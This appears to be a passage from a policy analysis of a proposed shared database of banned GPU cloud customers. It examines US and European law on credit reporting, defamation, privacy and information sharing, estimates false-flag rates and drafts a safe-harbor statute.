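The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers organizations that regularly collect or evaluate information on individuals to supply reports on them, whether for a fee or as a nonprofit cooperative. The act applies to reports that bear on matters such as a person's creditworthiness, character or reputation, and that help a business decide on credit, employment or certain other transactions the person starts. ChexSystems, which tells US banks about customers whose accounts other banks closed, operates under the act.

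A central register that included a student who wanted to rent one GPU could plausibly qualify. A record on Ostrel as a company would not, because the act protects only individuals. Whether it covers a director who applies on the company's behalf is less certain. The act also exempts a company's report of its own dealings with a customer, so one provider could tell another about a ban without becoming a consumer reporting agency. An operator that collected such reports from many providers might become one.

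The status brings substantial duties. The operator must:

- follow reasonable procedures to ensure the greatest possible accuracy;
- show people their files on request;
- investigate disputes, normally within 30 days;
- leave out most negative information after seven years;
- supply reports only for purposes that the act allows.

A provider that refuses someone because of a report must tell the person, name the agency that supplied the report, and explain the right to get a free copy and dispute errors. There is no general exception for suspected wrongdoers, so a provider could not keep secret a refusal based on the database. For willful violations, a person can recover $100 to $1,000 without proving any loss, so total damages in a class action can be large.

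In return, the act generally bars people from suing the agency, the company that supplied the information or the company that used it for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence over what they learn through the act's disclosures. This immunity does not cover false information supplied with malice or willful intent to harm the person. An operator that expected to hold many individuals' records might therefore prefer to accept the status and its duties rather than design around them.

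### Critics and defenders

Critics can point to a Dutch tax authority blacklist that, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, combined facts with suspicions and labelled many people as possible fraudsters. People who had done nothing wrong could not get off it. A cloud refusal usually matters less than a tax investigation, but grade 1 records such as Tarnwick's would bring the same mixture of facts and suspicions into a cloud database.

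ITIF notes that foreign customers may also not want outsiders to know how they use cloud services, because the work can involve trade secrets. A rival could learn something about Quillmere's research from a record that its "protein modeling" needed 2,000 GPUs, even if the record named no individuals.

Defenders reply that keeping the information private also protects wrongdoers. The Nederlandse Vereniging van Banken and the other associations behind the financial scheme argue that people who abuse the system rarely stop at one firm, and that telling only the police does little to protect the next one. They see no effective alternative to the scheme. The Dutch regulator accepted this argument.

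The scheme's safeguards also let people complain to Kifid, the Dutch financial complaints body. In a binding ruling, Kifid (2026) said that firms must meet high standards before they list someone, but it let all of the bank's entries in that case stand.

The defenders' argument would be harder to make for GPUs. Banks and insurers could show regulators a long history of fraudsters moving between firms. Without a public case of a refused GPU customer moving to another provider, a regulator could reasonably doubt that sharing is necessary. Providers could look for evidence by asking a regulator to approve a one-time test. Several providers would give an independent body coded identifiers from accounts they had closed for confirmed abuse, and the body would check for matches, publish only the number found, and then delete the codes.

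## False entries and defamation

An entry can satisfy antitrust and privacy law and still be wrong. When bad applicants are rare, most flags will be wrong. Suppose 1,000,000 people and companies apply for GPUs, and 100 of them are bad. If screening flags 90% of the bad applicants and 0.5% of the rest, it produces 90 correct flags and about 5,000 wrong ones, so fewer than 2% of the flags are correct.

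The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common bad applicants are. *Locked out*, Lipson's investigation for the British consumer group Which?, cites an Experian figure that banks identify about one in 100 current account applications as fraudulent. At that rate, the same screening would produce 9,000 correct flags and 4,950 wrong ones, so about 65% of flags would be correct. A system that works tolerably well against stolen cards could be nearly useless for finding a weapons program's front company, because such companies are much rarer.

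### From one mistake to ten refusals

Without a shared database, an honest applicant refused by one provider can usually rent from another. Suppose there are ten providers, and each of the other nine has an independent 50% chance of refusing the applicant for the same reason as the first. The chance that all nine refuse is 0.5^9, or about 0.2%, so about 10 of the 5,000 wrongly flagged applicants would find no provider.

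If members of the database refuse 98% of flagged applicants, as in the earlier calculation, the chance that all nine refuse is 0.98^9, or about 83%. Nearly 4,200 honest applicants would find no provider, along with 75 bad ones. The strictness that makes sharing effective against bad applicants also makes it hard for wrongly flagged applicants to get service.

An evidence threshold would greatly change these numbers. Suppose half of the correct flags met it, but only one in 100 of the wrong ones. The database would then hold 45 correct entries and 50 wrong ones, and about 42 honest applicants would find no provider. If only one wrong flag in 1,000 met the threshold, 90% of entries would be correct. However, the 45 bad applicants whose flags did not meet the threshold could apply to the next provider without a record. A threshold would also not prevent false matches, in which a check wrongly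 links an applicant to someone else's record.

### Wrongful listings in existing schemes

The best figures on wrongful listings concern Cifas. In 2022–23 the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, received at least 1,155 complaints mentioning Cifas. Lipson says it upheld 31% of them, which would be about 360. Cifas replied that extremely few cases were overturned compared with the 409,000 its members recorded in 2022. On these figures, the overturned share would be about 0.09%.

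That percentage probably understates the error rate, since most Cifas cases involve a victim who has no accusation to dispute. Members filed about 70,000 cases of misuse of facility, which accuse the account holder, and 360 is about 0.5% of those. Some people also can't complain because they don't know about the entry. Lipson found that a firm does not have to tell customers when it files a marker (an entry against their name), so some learn of it only after other companies refuse them. But an upheld complaint may mean only that the firm lacked proof. The true number is uncertain, and an MP asked the Home Office (2025) for an estimate.

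The Financial Ombudsman Service's decisions show more clearly how a wrong entry affects someone. In *DRN-6003168*, a customer complained in August 2025 about a false-application marker that the finance company Think Money had filed in 2022. Think Money admitted its mistake, deleted the marker and offered him £150. In *DRN 5946650* (2025), the ombudsman ordered Santander to remove a marker that had made it harder for a customer to remortgage, and to pay him £200. According to *DRN 6003511*, an employer told a woman that a marker from the retailer Freemans had put her job at risk. Freemans rejected her complaint about it. Payments of £150 or £200 give firms little financial reason to avoid mistakes.

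MATCH may produce more doubtful entries than Cifas because its standard of evidence is lower. A merchant that wants a mistaken entry removed must first persuade the company that ended its account.

Some anecdotal evidence also suggests that wrong flags fall more heavily on particular groups. Tim Thomas, a lawyer whose firm handles 40 to 60 disputes a year over account closures and Cifas markers, told Lipson that he often saw "a degree of racial profiling" of Nigerian clients. Sterling is hard to obtain in Nigeria, so legitimate business money may pass through several acquaintances and look suspicious to the bank that receives it. According to Middle East Eye's *UK mosque wins apology over 'terrorism' database listing*, HSBC closed the account of Finsbury Park Mosque in London in 2014, and HSBC and other banks closed the accounts of several other Muslim people and charities at about the same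 time. Neither source compares closure rates between groups.

Cloud providers could easily cause a similar pattern. The November 2026 rule requires large data centers to check for Chinese ownership, so honest companies with Chinese founders or investors will probably attract more suspicion. If half of the 5,000 wrong flags fell on a tenth of the applicants, an honest applicant in that group would face a 2.5% chance of a wrong flag, nine times the chance for everyone else.

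### What makes an entry defamatory

A customer harmed by a false entry may be able to sue for defamation, and companies can sue as well as people. In the United States the customer generally has to show four things:

1. The provider made a false statement of fact that would damage the customer's reputation.
2. The provider published it, which means only that someone other than the customer received it. One employee of one other member is enough.
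3. The provider was at fault, usually by being at least careless.
4. The statement caused harm. Courts presume harm from some statements, such as an accusation of crime or of dishonesty in business.

Under English law, a provider that defends an entry as true must prove it, but the customer must show serious harm to its reputation, which for a business means serious financial loss.

A true statement is not defamatory. Opinions are generally safe too, because nobody can prove them false. But in 1990 the US Supreme Court held that adding "in my opinion" does not protect an accusation that implies false facts. For example, "We suspect this company of evading export rules" suggests that the provider knows something that supports the suspicion.

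A company that repeats someone else's false statement is generally as liable as the original speaker. A provider that copied another member's accusation into its own entry would be taking responsibility for the accusation without having seen the evidence.

### Qualified privilege

The main defense for an honest mistake is qualified privilege, which protects statements made in good faith to people with a legitimate interest in them. A federal court in Arkansas applied it to credit reports in 1882, in *Erber & Stickler v. R. G. Dun & Co.* The privilege covered answers to questions, as well as unrequested information if the recipient had an interest in it and a relationship with the speaker that made sharing it proper.

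A direct query about an applicant fits this rule well, but a database that sends every new entry to all members fits it less well because most members will never deal with the customer. Members would have a stronger defense if they could see an entry only when the customer applied to them.

A provider can lose the privilege by acting with malice, which in defamation law usually includes knowing that a statement is false or being reckless about whether it is. Copying an entry despite clear reasons to doubt it could count as reckless. A provider can also lose the privilege by sharing the statement with people who have no need to know. In most US states ordinary carelessness does not forfeit the privilege, though some courts also require reasonable grounds for the statement.

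Not every state gives credit agencies this defense. *Libel and Slander*, a law review note on a 1973 case, lists Idaho and Georgia as the only exceptions. The Supreme Court of Vermont also rejected the defense in *Greenmoss Builders, Inc. v. Dun & Bradstreet, Inc.* (1983).

Dun & Bradstreet, a credit reporting agency, told five subscribers in July 1976 that Greenmoss, a building contractor, had filed for bankruptcy. A 17-year-old student, whom the agency paid $200 a year to read Vermont's bankruptcy petitions, had mistaken a former employee's filing for the company's. The agency routinely checked such reports with the company concerned but did not check this one. Greenmoss found out the same day only because its president happened to be meeting with its bank. The bank's representative never really believed the report, but the bank still put off considering further credit.

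Greenmoss asked who else had received the report, and Dun & Bradstreet refused to say. About a week later the agency sent out a correction, which Greenmoss thought implied that Greenmoss had caused the error. A jury awarded Greenmoss $50,000 in compensatory and $300,000 in punitive damages. The Vermont court refused the agency a privilege partly because an individual is less able to bear the cost of a false report than a company that sells such reports. It also found ample evidence that the agency had acted recklessly, so the agency might have lost the privilege in other states too.

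In *Dun & Bradstreet, Inc. v. Greenmoss Builders, Inc.* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court let the award stand. The Constitution limits presumed and punitive damages when a false statement involves a matter of public concern, and five justices agreed that the credit report did not involve one. Three of them stressed that only five subscribers had received it, in confidence. Keeping a cloud database confidential therefore supports a claim of privilege, but makes large awards easier to obtain if the privilege fails. A provider could argue that chip smuggling is a matter of public concern, though a court might give more weight to the small, private audience.

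British judges refused the privilege in 1908 to a company that sold credit reports for profit, but allowed it in 1916 to a traders' association that answered a member's inquiry. A nonprofit consortium of providers would be closer to the association.

### A mosque in the "Terrorism" category

The category an entry appears in can also make it defamatory. Banks pay for access to World-Check, a database of people and organizations that may be risky customers. While Thomson Reuters owned World-Check, the database listed Finsbury Park Mosque under "Terrorism". The mosque's profile relied on press reports from long before its reorganization and the 2010 founding of the company that runs it, according to Inforrm's *Statement in Open Court, World-Check database apologises to Mosque over “terrorism” allegation* (2017).

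The mosque learned of the profile from the BBC in June 2015. By then its bank had closed its account and several other banks had refused it, and the mosque inferred that the profile was the reason. It sued for libel in March 2016. Thomson Reuters admitted that the profile falsely alleged grounds to suspect continuing connections to terrorism, though the company had not intended that meaning. It withdrew the allegation and agreed to pay £10,000 and legal costs, according to The Baron's *Thomson Reuters agrees to pay damages to mosque over false terrorism allegation* (2017). Because the parties settled, no court decided whether qualified privilege would have protected World-Check.

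The law firm Brett Wilson (2017) noted that World-Check held more than 2.5 million profiles and required users to keep them secret. The firm added that companies, unlike individuals, had no legal right to see their entries. Most large GPU customers are companies, so a cloud scheme would need its own rules to let them see their entries.

The mosque's case shows how reason codes can mislead. A provider might write a careful note about an applicant's Shenzhen parent company but file it under "Export evasion" because no other code fits, and a busy sales team may read only the code.

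### Spam lists and interference with business

Spamhaus, a British nonprofit, runs a misconduct database closer to the cloud industry. It lists the internet addresses of known spammers, and internet providers use the list to block their email. An Illinois marketing company, e360, sued Spamhaus for defamation and for interfering with its business. Spamhaus stopped defending the case, and the trial court awarded e360 $11,715,000 by default. After an appeal and a trial on damages, the award fell to $27,002. In *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (2011), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reduced it to $3.

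The court never decided whether the listing was defamatory, because Spamhaus's default had settled that question against it. The award shrank because e360 failed to prove its losses. It had missed court deadlines, and its estimates ranged from $11.7 million to $135 million. Its only solid figure was about $27,000 a month in payments from three customers it had lost, from which it had not deducted its costs. A GPU customer that lost a contract and kept good financial records could recover much more.

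*Judge Kocoras Cuts Down $11MM Award Against Spamhaus to $27,000*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argued that Spamhaus had a viable defense under Section 230, a US law that protects online services when they filter objectionable material. That defense would suit a list of addresses used in attacks better than a record about a company's owners.

The interference claims covered both e360's existing contracts and business it expected to win. A database entry might similarly cause a cloud customer's current provider to close its account or a new provider to reject its application. A plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant interfered intentionally and improperly, and passing on truthful information is usually not improper. A provider that can prove its entry is true therefore has a good defense against both defamation and interference claims.

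### Wording the three sample records

"Refused on this date" is much safer than "suspected of evasion", because the provider can prove the refusal from its own files. The three sample records could use similarly factual wording.

| Record | Wording the provider can prove | Wording that invites a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| R: Tarnwick Vision | Application refused September 14, 2026; card, company and connection from different countries | Suspected card fraud |
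| S: Quillmere Lab | Increase refused; source of funds not explained; account remains open | Suspected of evasion |
| B: Ostrel Data | Account closed; its machines attacked two organizations | Ostrel hacked a hospital |

Factual wording does not remove all the risk, since courts consider what a reader would understand from the whole entry. In a database called a fraud register, the word "refused" may suggest fraud. The operator could choose a neutral name and display the evidence grade beside every reason code.

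Tarnwick's record would be hard to defend if it mentioned fraud. A provider could look reckless if its software sent out thousands of fraud accusations and the provider knew that most were wrong.

The provider has one accurate fact about Quillmere and a question that Quillmere hasn't answered. A customer may have an innocent reason for not answering. For example, Greenmoss stopped giving Dun & Bradstreet financial data because of their dispute, and the agency then gave it a "blank rating", meaning that it was difficult to classify. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN617728*, Tesco had filed markers against a customer whose explanation differed from her aunt's. The ombudsman understood Tesco's concern but decided that Tesco should remove the markers, because the Cifas test "requires more than just a suspicion or concern". Under a similar test, Quillmere would stay out of the main database.

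Ostrel's provider could prove the attacks but not that the registered director took part in them. Listing the director as a hacker would be an accusation of crime, and a US court might presume damages if the accusation proved false.

### Correction and appeal

Under Cifas' *Complaints Form*, a person who disputes an entry must first complain to the member that filed it. If the answer doesn't satisfy them, Cifas reviews the case. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Fraud markers*, the ombudsman can also consider a complaint against the firm, but not against the database operator. Refused GPU customers have no equivalent ombudsman, so their last resort would be a lawsuit, which Thomas describes as extremely expensive even in the banking cases he handles.

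A cloud scheme could use the following procedure:

1. The provider's notice to the customer includes the reason code, the date and instructions for disputing the entry.
2. When the customer disputes it, the operator marks the entry as disputed the same day.
3. The filing provider has ten working days to send the operator its evidence. If it sends none, the operator deletes the entry.
4. A reviewer who had no part in the original decision keeps, rewrites or deletes the entry.
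5. The operator sends any correction to every member that viewed the entry, and tells the customer who they are. The correction makes clear that the filing provider was at fault.
6. A customer who still disagrees can go to an independent arbitrator, whom the members pay.

The fifth step, which requires the operator to log who reads each entry, deals with both of Greenmoss's complaints. Spamhaus could not keep such a log because it published its list free online.

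The time needed to review appeals would depend on the evidence threshold. If a fifth of the 5,000 wrongly flagged applicants appealed and each case took three hours, reviewers would need 3,000 hours. With only 50 wrong entries, they would need 30 hours.

Critics can object that dishonest customers will appeal too. Cifas' *Nearly a quarter of young adults admit to bank loan fraud* (2025) reports a survey in which 24% of people aged 25 to 34 admitted that in the past year they, or someone they knew, had falsely told a bank that a loan application was fraudulent to avoid repaying the loan. This figure includes people who only knew someone who had lied, so the share who lied themselves must be smaller. The ombudsman also rejects more than two thirds of complaints that mention Cifas, though a rejected complaint is not necessarily dishonest.

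A front company could appeal with forged documents, or use the process to learn how it was detected. If the operator suspended every disputed entry, a banned customer could also gain several days of access just by filing an appeal.

The objection is weakest for entries with little evidence. If everyone in the opening example appealed, honest applicants would bring about 98% of the appeals, so the operator should probably hide a disputed grade 1 entry until someone reviews it. A grade 3 entry could stay visible with a note that the customer disputes it. Reviewers could tell customers the reason for an entry without describing the detection method. Appeals can also produce useful evidence. Quillmere would have to explain who was paying, and Ostrel's director would have to explain how an intruder came to use the laptop that opened the account.

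## What a legal safe harbor would need to cover

Careful wording and a fair appeals process would make lawsuits over a shared database less likely, but a flagged customer could still sue. In the United States, a provider that shared Ostrel Data's record would probably win the case. The Stored Communications Act lets it give customer records to another company, antitrust law lets competitors exchange facts about abuse, and a true statement is not defamatory. But the provider might spend years and a lot of money defending an entry that mostly helped its competitors. A safe harbor would let a judge dismiss such a case at the start.

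### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Cloud providers already have one safe harbor, which the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created for warnings about cyberattacks. The conditions are in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* and the definitions that go with it:

1. **Content.** The information must be a "cyber threat indicator". This means that it is necessary to describe or identify some feature of a threat, such as an attacker's method, a security weakness or the harm done. A catch-all category includes any other attribute of a threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it.
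2. **Purpose.** The company must be sharing to protect an information system or the information on it.
3. **Personal information.** Before sharing, the company must remove personal details that it knows are not directly related to the threat. Staff or software can do this.
4. **Security.** Sender and recipient must both guard the information against unauthorized access.
5. **Restrictions.** The recipient must obey any lawful limits that the sender places on its use.

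If a company meets these conditions, courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit against it for sharing or receiving an indicator, under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024). The act also overrides conflicting federal and state laws, including state privacy laws, according to the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024). An antitrust exemption lets competitors exchange indicators and help each other investigate threats. The liability provision does not require the information to be accurate or the sender to act in good faith.

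The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* limits this protection in ways that matter for a customer database. The act does not permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists. It also leaves contracts and terms of service intact, so a provider that had promised a customer confidentiality might still face a contract claim, which a court would have to reconcile with the ban on lawsuits. Section 314(b) avoids this problem by explicitly covering contract claims.

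### Applying the act to the sample records

The U.S. Code defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or the information on it. The definition excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service.

Much of Ostrel's record would qualify. The attacks were clearly a threat, and the 2024 guidance allows a newspaper to share the internet addresses behind an attack on its website. It also allows sharing the sender's address on a malicious email, even if the address identifies a person. The same reasoning would probably extend to the laptop that logged in during Ostrel's attacks. The payment card is less certain, because it identifies who paid for the account, who may not be the attacker.

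The director's name is an even harder case. A provider must remove personal information only if it knows the information is unrelated to the threat, and Ostrel's provider doesn't know whether the director was involved. But a name counts as an indicator only if it is necessary to describe or identify the threat, and the other details may be enough for that, so leaving the name out would be safer.

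Even in Ostrel's case, the act may not protect a provider that made a mistake. If the attacks had come from a different customer's machines, Ostrel could argue that the entry described no threat and so was never an indicator. The provider would reply that the act protects honest reports of what may be a threat. A judge who had to settle that question could not dismiss the case quickly.

Tarnwick Vision's record almost certainly falls outside the act. Its application contained mismatched details, but it never had an account it could have used to harm anything. Quillmere Lab asked for more GPUs and did not explain who was paying, which does not threaten an information system either.

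The applicant that hid its parent company in Shenzhen would probably fall outside the definition too, because a customer evading export rules may use the machines as any paying customer would. The provider could argue that the lie made the customer's access unauthorized, but the definition also requires possible harm to a system or its information. Evidence that the customer planned to build hacking tools would give the provider a better argument. The act therefore covers the cases that worried the IST working group much better than those behind the November 2026 export rule.

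### An act that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is in force in early December 2026, but it expires on December 11 unless Congress extends it again. It first lapsed on September 30, 2025. On November 12, Congress renewed it until January 30, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires*, 2025). A law signed on February 3 extended it to the end of September and retroactively covered the earlier lapse (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A stopgap funding bill set the current expiration date (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, September 2026).

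The House version of the annual defense bill, unlike the Senate version, would extend the act for ten years. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that 35 business groups had asked Congress to adopt the House text. They argued that AI now lets attackers exploit weaknesses so quickly that defenders need legal certainty to keep up. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wants any long renewal to include limits on the government's cybersecurity agency, which he accuses of threatening free speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) describes the same dispute.

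Renewing the act would not extend it to Tarnwick, Quillmere or the Shenzhen subsidiary. Some 2025 renewal bills would have changed the law's substance, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*, but the November 2025 extension left it unchanged.

Repeated expiry is a problem for a database that keeps entries for years. If the act lapsed again, it would still protect earlier sharing and information that companies had already obtained under it. Ostrel's entry, filed in October 2026, would therefore probably stay protected. A provider that filed a new entry during the lapse would get the act's protection only if Congress renewed it retroactively.

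### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a different kind of protection. Under Section 708, the government can sponsor agreements among competitors that help meet national defense needs. Members get a defense to antitrust claims. Under the U.S. Code, an agreement among GPU providers would need the following steps:

1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official with the attorney general's approval, consults the industry.
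2. The official chairs meetings with the providers, the Justice Department and the FTC. The government announces each meeting at least seven days ahead, generally lets interested people attend, and keeps a full transcript.
3. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
4. The attorney general finds that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose, and that the purpose needs an agreement at all.
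5. The agreement takes effect for five years, and the government can renew it. Officials must actively supervise it.

Section 708 has no expiry date of its own, and the government uses it. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) approved an updated agreement among nuclear fuel companies. According to a Federal Register notice (2026), that agreement stems from an executive order directing the energy secretary to use Section 708.

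The defense would appeal to GPU providers mainly because it could in principle cover a joint refusal to serve flagged customers, which the 2015 act excludes. But the attorney general would struggle to make the finding in step 4, because providers can already exchange facts and decide separately whom to serve. That harms competition less than a joint refusal and would achieve most of the same benefit.

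The supervision would also create legal problems. A federal employee must attend every meeting held to carry out the agreement, and members must let the Justice Department and the FTC inspect their related records. If those records named customers, opening them to officials could conflict with the Stored Communications Act and would strengthen the argument that providers were acting as government agents.

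Section 708 does not protect against defamation or privacy claims. It offers a defense to breach of contract only if action taken under the agreement during an emergency was the main cause of the breach. It might suit a short, serious crisis, such as a campaign to obtain computing power for a weapons program, but not routine screening.

### The contents of a new statute

A new law would have to protect the sharing of confirmed facts about payment fraud, hidden ownership and export evasion, as well as attacks. The table shows one possible version, using parts of existing laws and schemes where they fit.

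| Clause | Contents | Obstacle it answers | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Providers, resellers and nonprofit operators that register each year and meet equal security standards | Recipients can't tell whom to trust; exclusion harms small rivals | Section 314(b) registration |
| Findings | Attacks, payment fraud, lies about identity or ownership, and export evasion, confirmed by staff; lesser suspicions only in reply to a member's question | The 2015 act covers only cyber threats; weak flags spread | Cifas' standard of proof; Section 314(b) for replies |
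| Uses | Investigating customers, meeting legal duties, and deciding whether to open, limit or close accounts | Members could use entries to win customers or set prices | Section 314(b) rules |
| Accuracy | Reasonable checks, saved evidence, prompt corrections and fixed expiry dates | False or outdated entries | Fair Credit Reporting Act |
| Notice | Notice to the customer and a decision on disputes within 30 days; members may delay notice during an investigation if they record why | Customers may never learn of an entry | Fair Credit Reporting Act; GDPR for the delay |
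| Claims | No lawsuits over sharing or receiving a qualifying entry, whether for defamation, interference, breach of contract or privacy | The cost of defending lawsuits | 2015 act; Section 314(b) for contracts |
| Independence | Antitrust exemption for exchanging entries, but none for agreeing to refuse a customer | Group boycotts | 2015 act |
| Government | No standing access, and no power to make members share | Limits on searches and on disclosing customer records | Stored Communications Act; 2015 act |
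| Supervisor | An agency that lists members, orders audits and publishes error rates | Nobody checks for unsupported or missing entries | Bank supervision |

Under these clauses, a provider could record Ostrel's attacks in the database. It could also record the Shenzhen subsidiary's false denial that it had a parent company, because staff had corporate records disproving it. If another member asked about Quillmere, the provider could say that the lab had not explained its funding, but it could not post that where every member's software would find it. The statute would not protect anyone who shared Tarnwick's record.

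The clause on claims would protect sharing information, but not a provider's decision to refuse a customer afterward. Providers can usually refuse new customers without giving a reason, so they need immunity less there. Leaving refusals unprotected would also keep discrimination law fully in force, which matters because ownership checks may fall unfairly on honest companies with Chinese founders. Industry critics could object that a provider might still be sued for closing an account, but that risk seems acceptable because it gives the provider a reason to investigate a match before acting on it.

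The government clause would have to address providers' reluctance to file bans that reveal their own mistakes. The 2015 act stops agencies from using shared indicators to regulate a company's lawful activity, but that would not protect a data center that had unlawfully supplied a forbidden customer. The new law could reduce the penalty for a provider that banned the customer, filed the entry promptly and reported its own violation. A complete pardon would go too far, because a data center could then supply such customers until it expected to be caught.

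The FTC would probably be a better supervisor than the Commerce Department. Commerce understands the export rules, but it also punishes companies that break them, so providers and foreign customers might see the database as part of export enforcement. The FTC already enforces antitrust law and the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Independent auditors could examine samples of entries and give the FTC only the totals, so the agency would not need access to customer records.

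Congress should also give the safe harbor no expiry date, or at least set one many years ahead. A provider has little reason to build software and train staff for a scheme whose legal protection may end within weeks.

### Whether immunity makes providers careless

The main objection to a safe harbor is that wrongly flagged people would be harmed by other companies' mistakes. The threat of a lawsuit gives a provider some reason to check its facts.

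Suppose that reviewing an entry costs the provider $150 in staff time and cuts the chance of an error from 10% to 1%. A wrong entry costs the customer $5,000, and half of the wronged customers recover that sum. The review is worthwhile overall, because it prevents $450 of expected harm for $150. Whether the provider does it depends on the law:

| Legal rule | Provider's expected cost without review | Provider's expected cost with review |
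|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $250 | $175 |
| Complete immunity | $0 | $150 |
| Immunity only after review | $250 | $150 |

Under complete immunity, a provider's cheapest option is to flag a customer without a careful review. If immunity depends on a proper review, reviewing first is cheaper, and the provider no longer pays for errors the review missed. Real savings would be larger because the example leaves out lawyers' fees.

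However, in this example, the threat makes reviewing cheaper than skipping reviews only if more than 30% of wronged customers recover their losses, and few would sue over a small account. A fixed payment for each wrong entry could help, but it would have to exceed $1,500 even if every wronged customer claimed it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act sets a maximum of $1,000 for willful violations. The supervisor would therefore need to audit members and withdraw protection from those that skip reviews.

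Defenders of broad immunity can point out that the 2015 act does not make immunity depend on accuracy. A draft included an exception for gross negligence and willful misconduct, but the enacted version does not. Such broad immunity seems reasonable for sharing an attacker's internet address, which providers can stop blocking after a few days, but an entry that names a company and stays in a database for three years can do much more damage.

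Defenders also argue that conditions bring back the lawsuits that immunity is supposed to prevent. If protection depends on "reasonable" checks, a customer can sue and demand a trial over what was reasonable. The statute could reduce this problem by using conditions that a judge can verify from a short file, such as the provider's registration, the name of the employee who reviewed the entry, the saved evidence and a copy of the notice to the customer. A customer who can show that the provider knew the entry was false should still be able to sue, as under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

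Immunity would not give providers a reason to file, since they lose nothing by not filing under any of the three rules. The members' contract could give them one by letting companies search the database only if they also report to it, as Cifas does.

### Customers and data centers abroad

A US statute cannot waive European law. The GDPR could still apply if a provider in Virginia shared the name of a German company's director, and the Dutch license requirement could still apply if an entry contained criminal data about a Dutch customer. English defamation law would still protect a customer with a reputation in England. US courts can refuse to enforce some foreign defamation judgments, but they could not protect a provider's assets in London.

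A lack of coverage abroad would be a serious gap in a law aimed at GPU customers, since the November 2026 rule is mostly about data centers outside the United States. Congress could set up a scheme for accounts with US providers and leave other countries to pass compatible laws. Other governments have written sharing rules for banks, such as Singapore's law for COSMIC and Article 75 of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, but neither covers cloud providers. Until compatible laws pass, providers that keep European entries separate would miss some customers who move between regions.

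### Routes that need no new statute

The sharing term that Kelly and Saade recommend for providers' terms of service would help against claims for breach of confidentiality. Providers could also put the term in their signup forms to cover applicants they refuse. It would not give members a truth defense against defamation claims over false accusations, or exempt them from antitrust law.

Members can also allocate losses among themselves, for example by agreeing that whoever files a false entry pays the legal costs of members that relied on it. This would give each member a reason to check its own entries and would leave customers' rights unchanged.

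**Agency letters and guidance.** The Justice Department could give a proposed database a favorable business review letter. It could also join the Department of Homeland Security in adding an example to the guidance on the 2015 act, showing when a banned account's card, email address and device count as indicators. The departments added examples in 2020 and clarifications in 2024, so a new example may be the easiest change to obtain. Providers can also use their comments on the November rule to ask whether searching a shared database would count toward their due diligence.

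These statements are easy to issue and could persuade cautious lawyers. But the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice say their guidance does not have the force of law, and a customer could still sue a provider that followed it.

Providers could start by listing only customers they had removed for proven attacks or payment fraud. They would have evidence for each entry, the 2015 act would cover many of the attacks, and European regulators would find the sharing easier to accept. Under the earlier assumptions, a customer banned by one of ten providers would have an 87% chance of getting into at least one of the other nine without a database. The database would cut that to 17% if the customer's identity still matched the entry.

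A database of bans would omit applicants whom providers refused at signup. The Shenzhen subsidiary never had an account, so the next provider it applied to would have to discover its parent company again.
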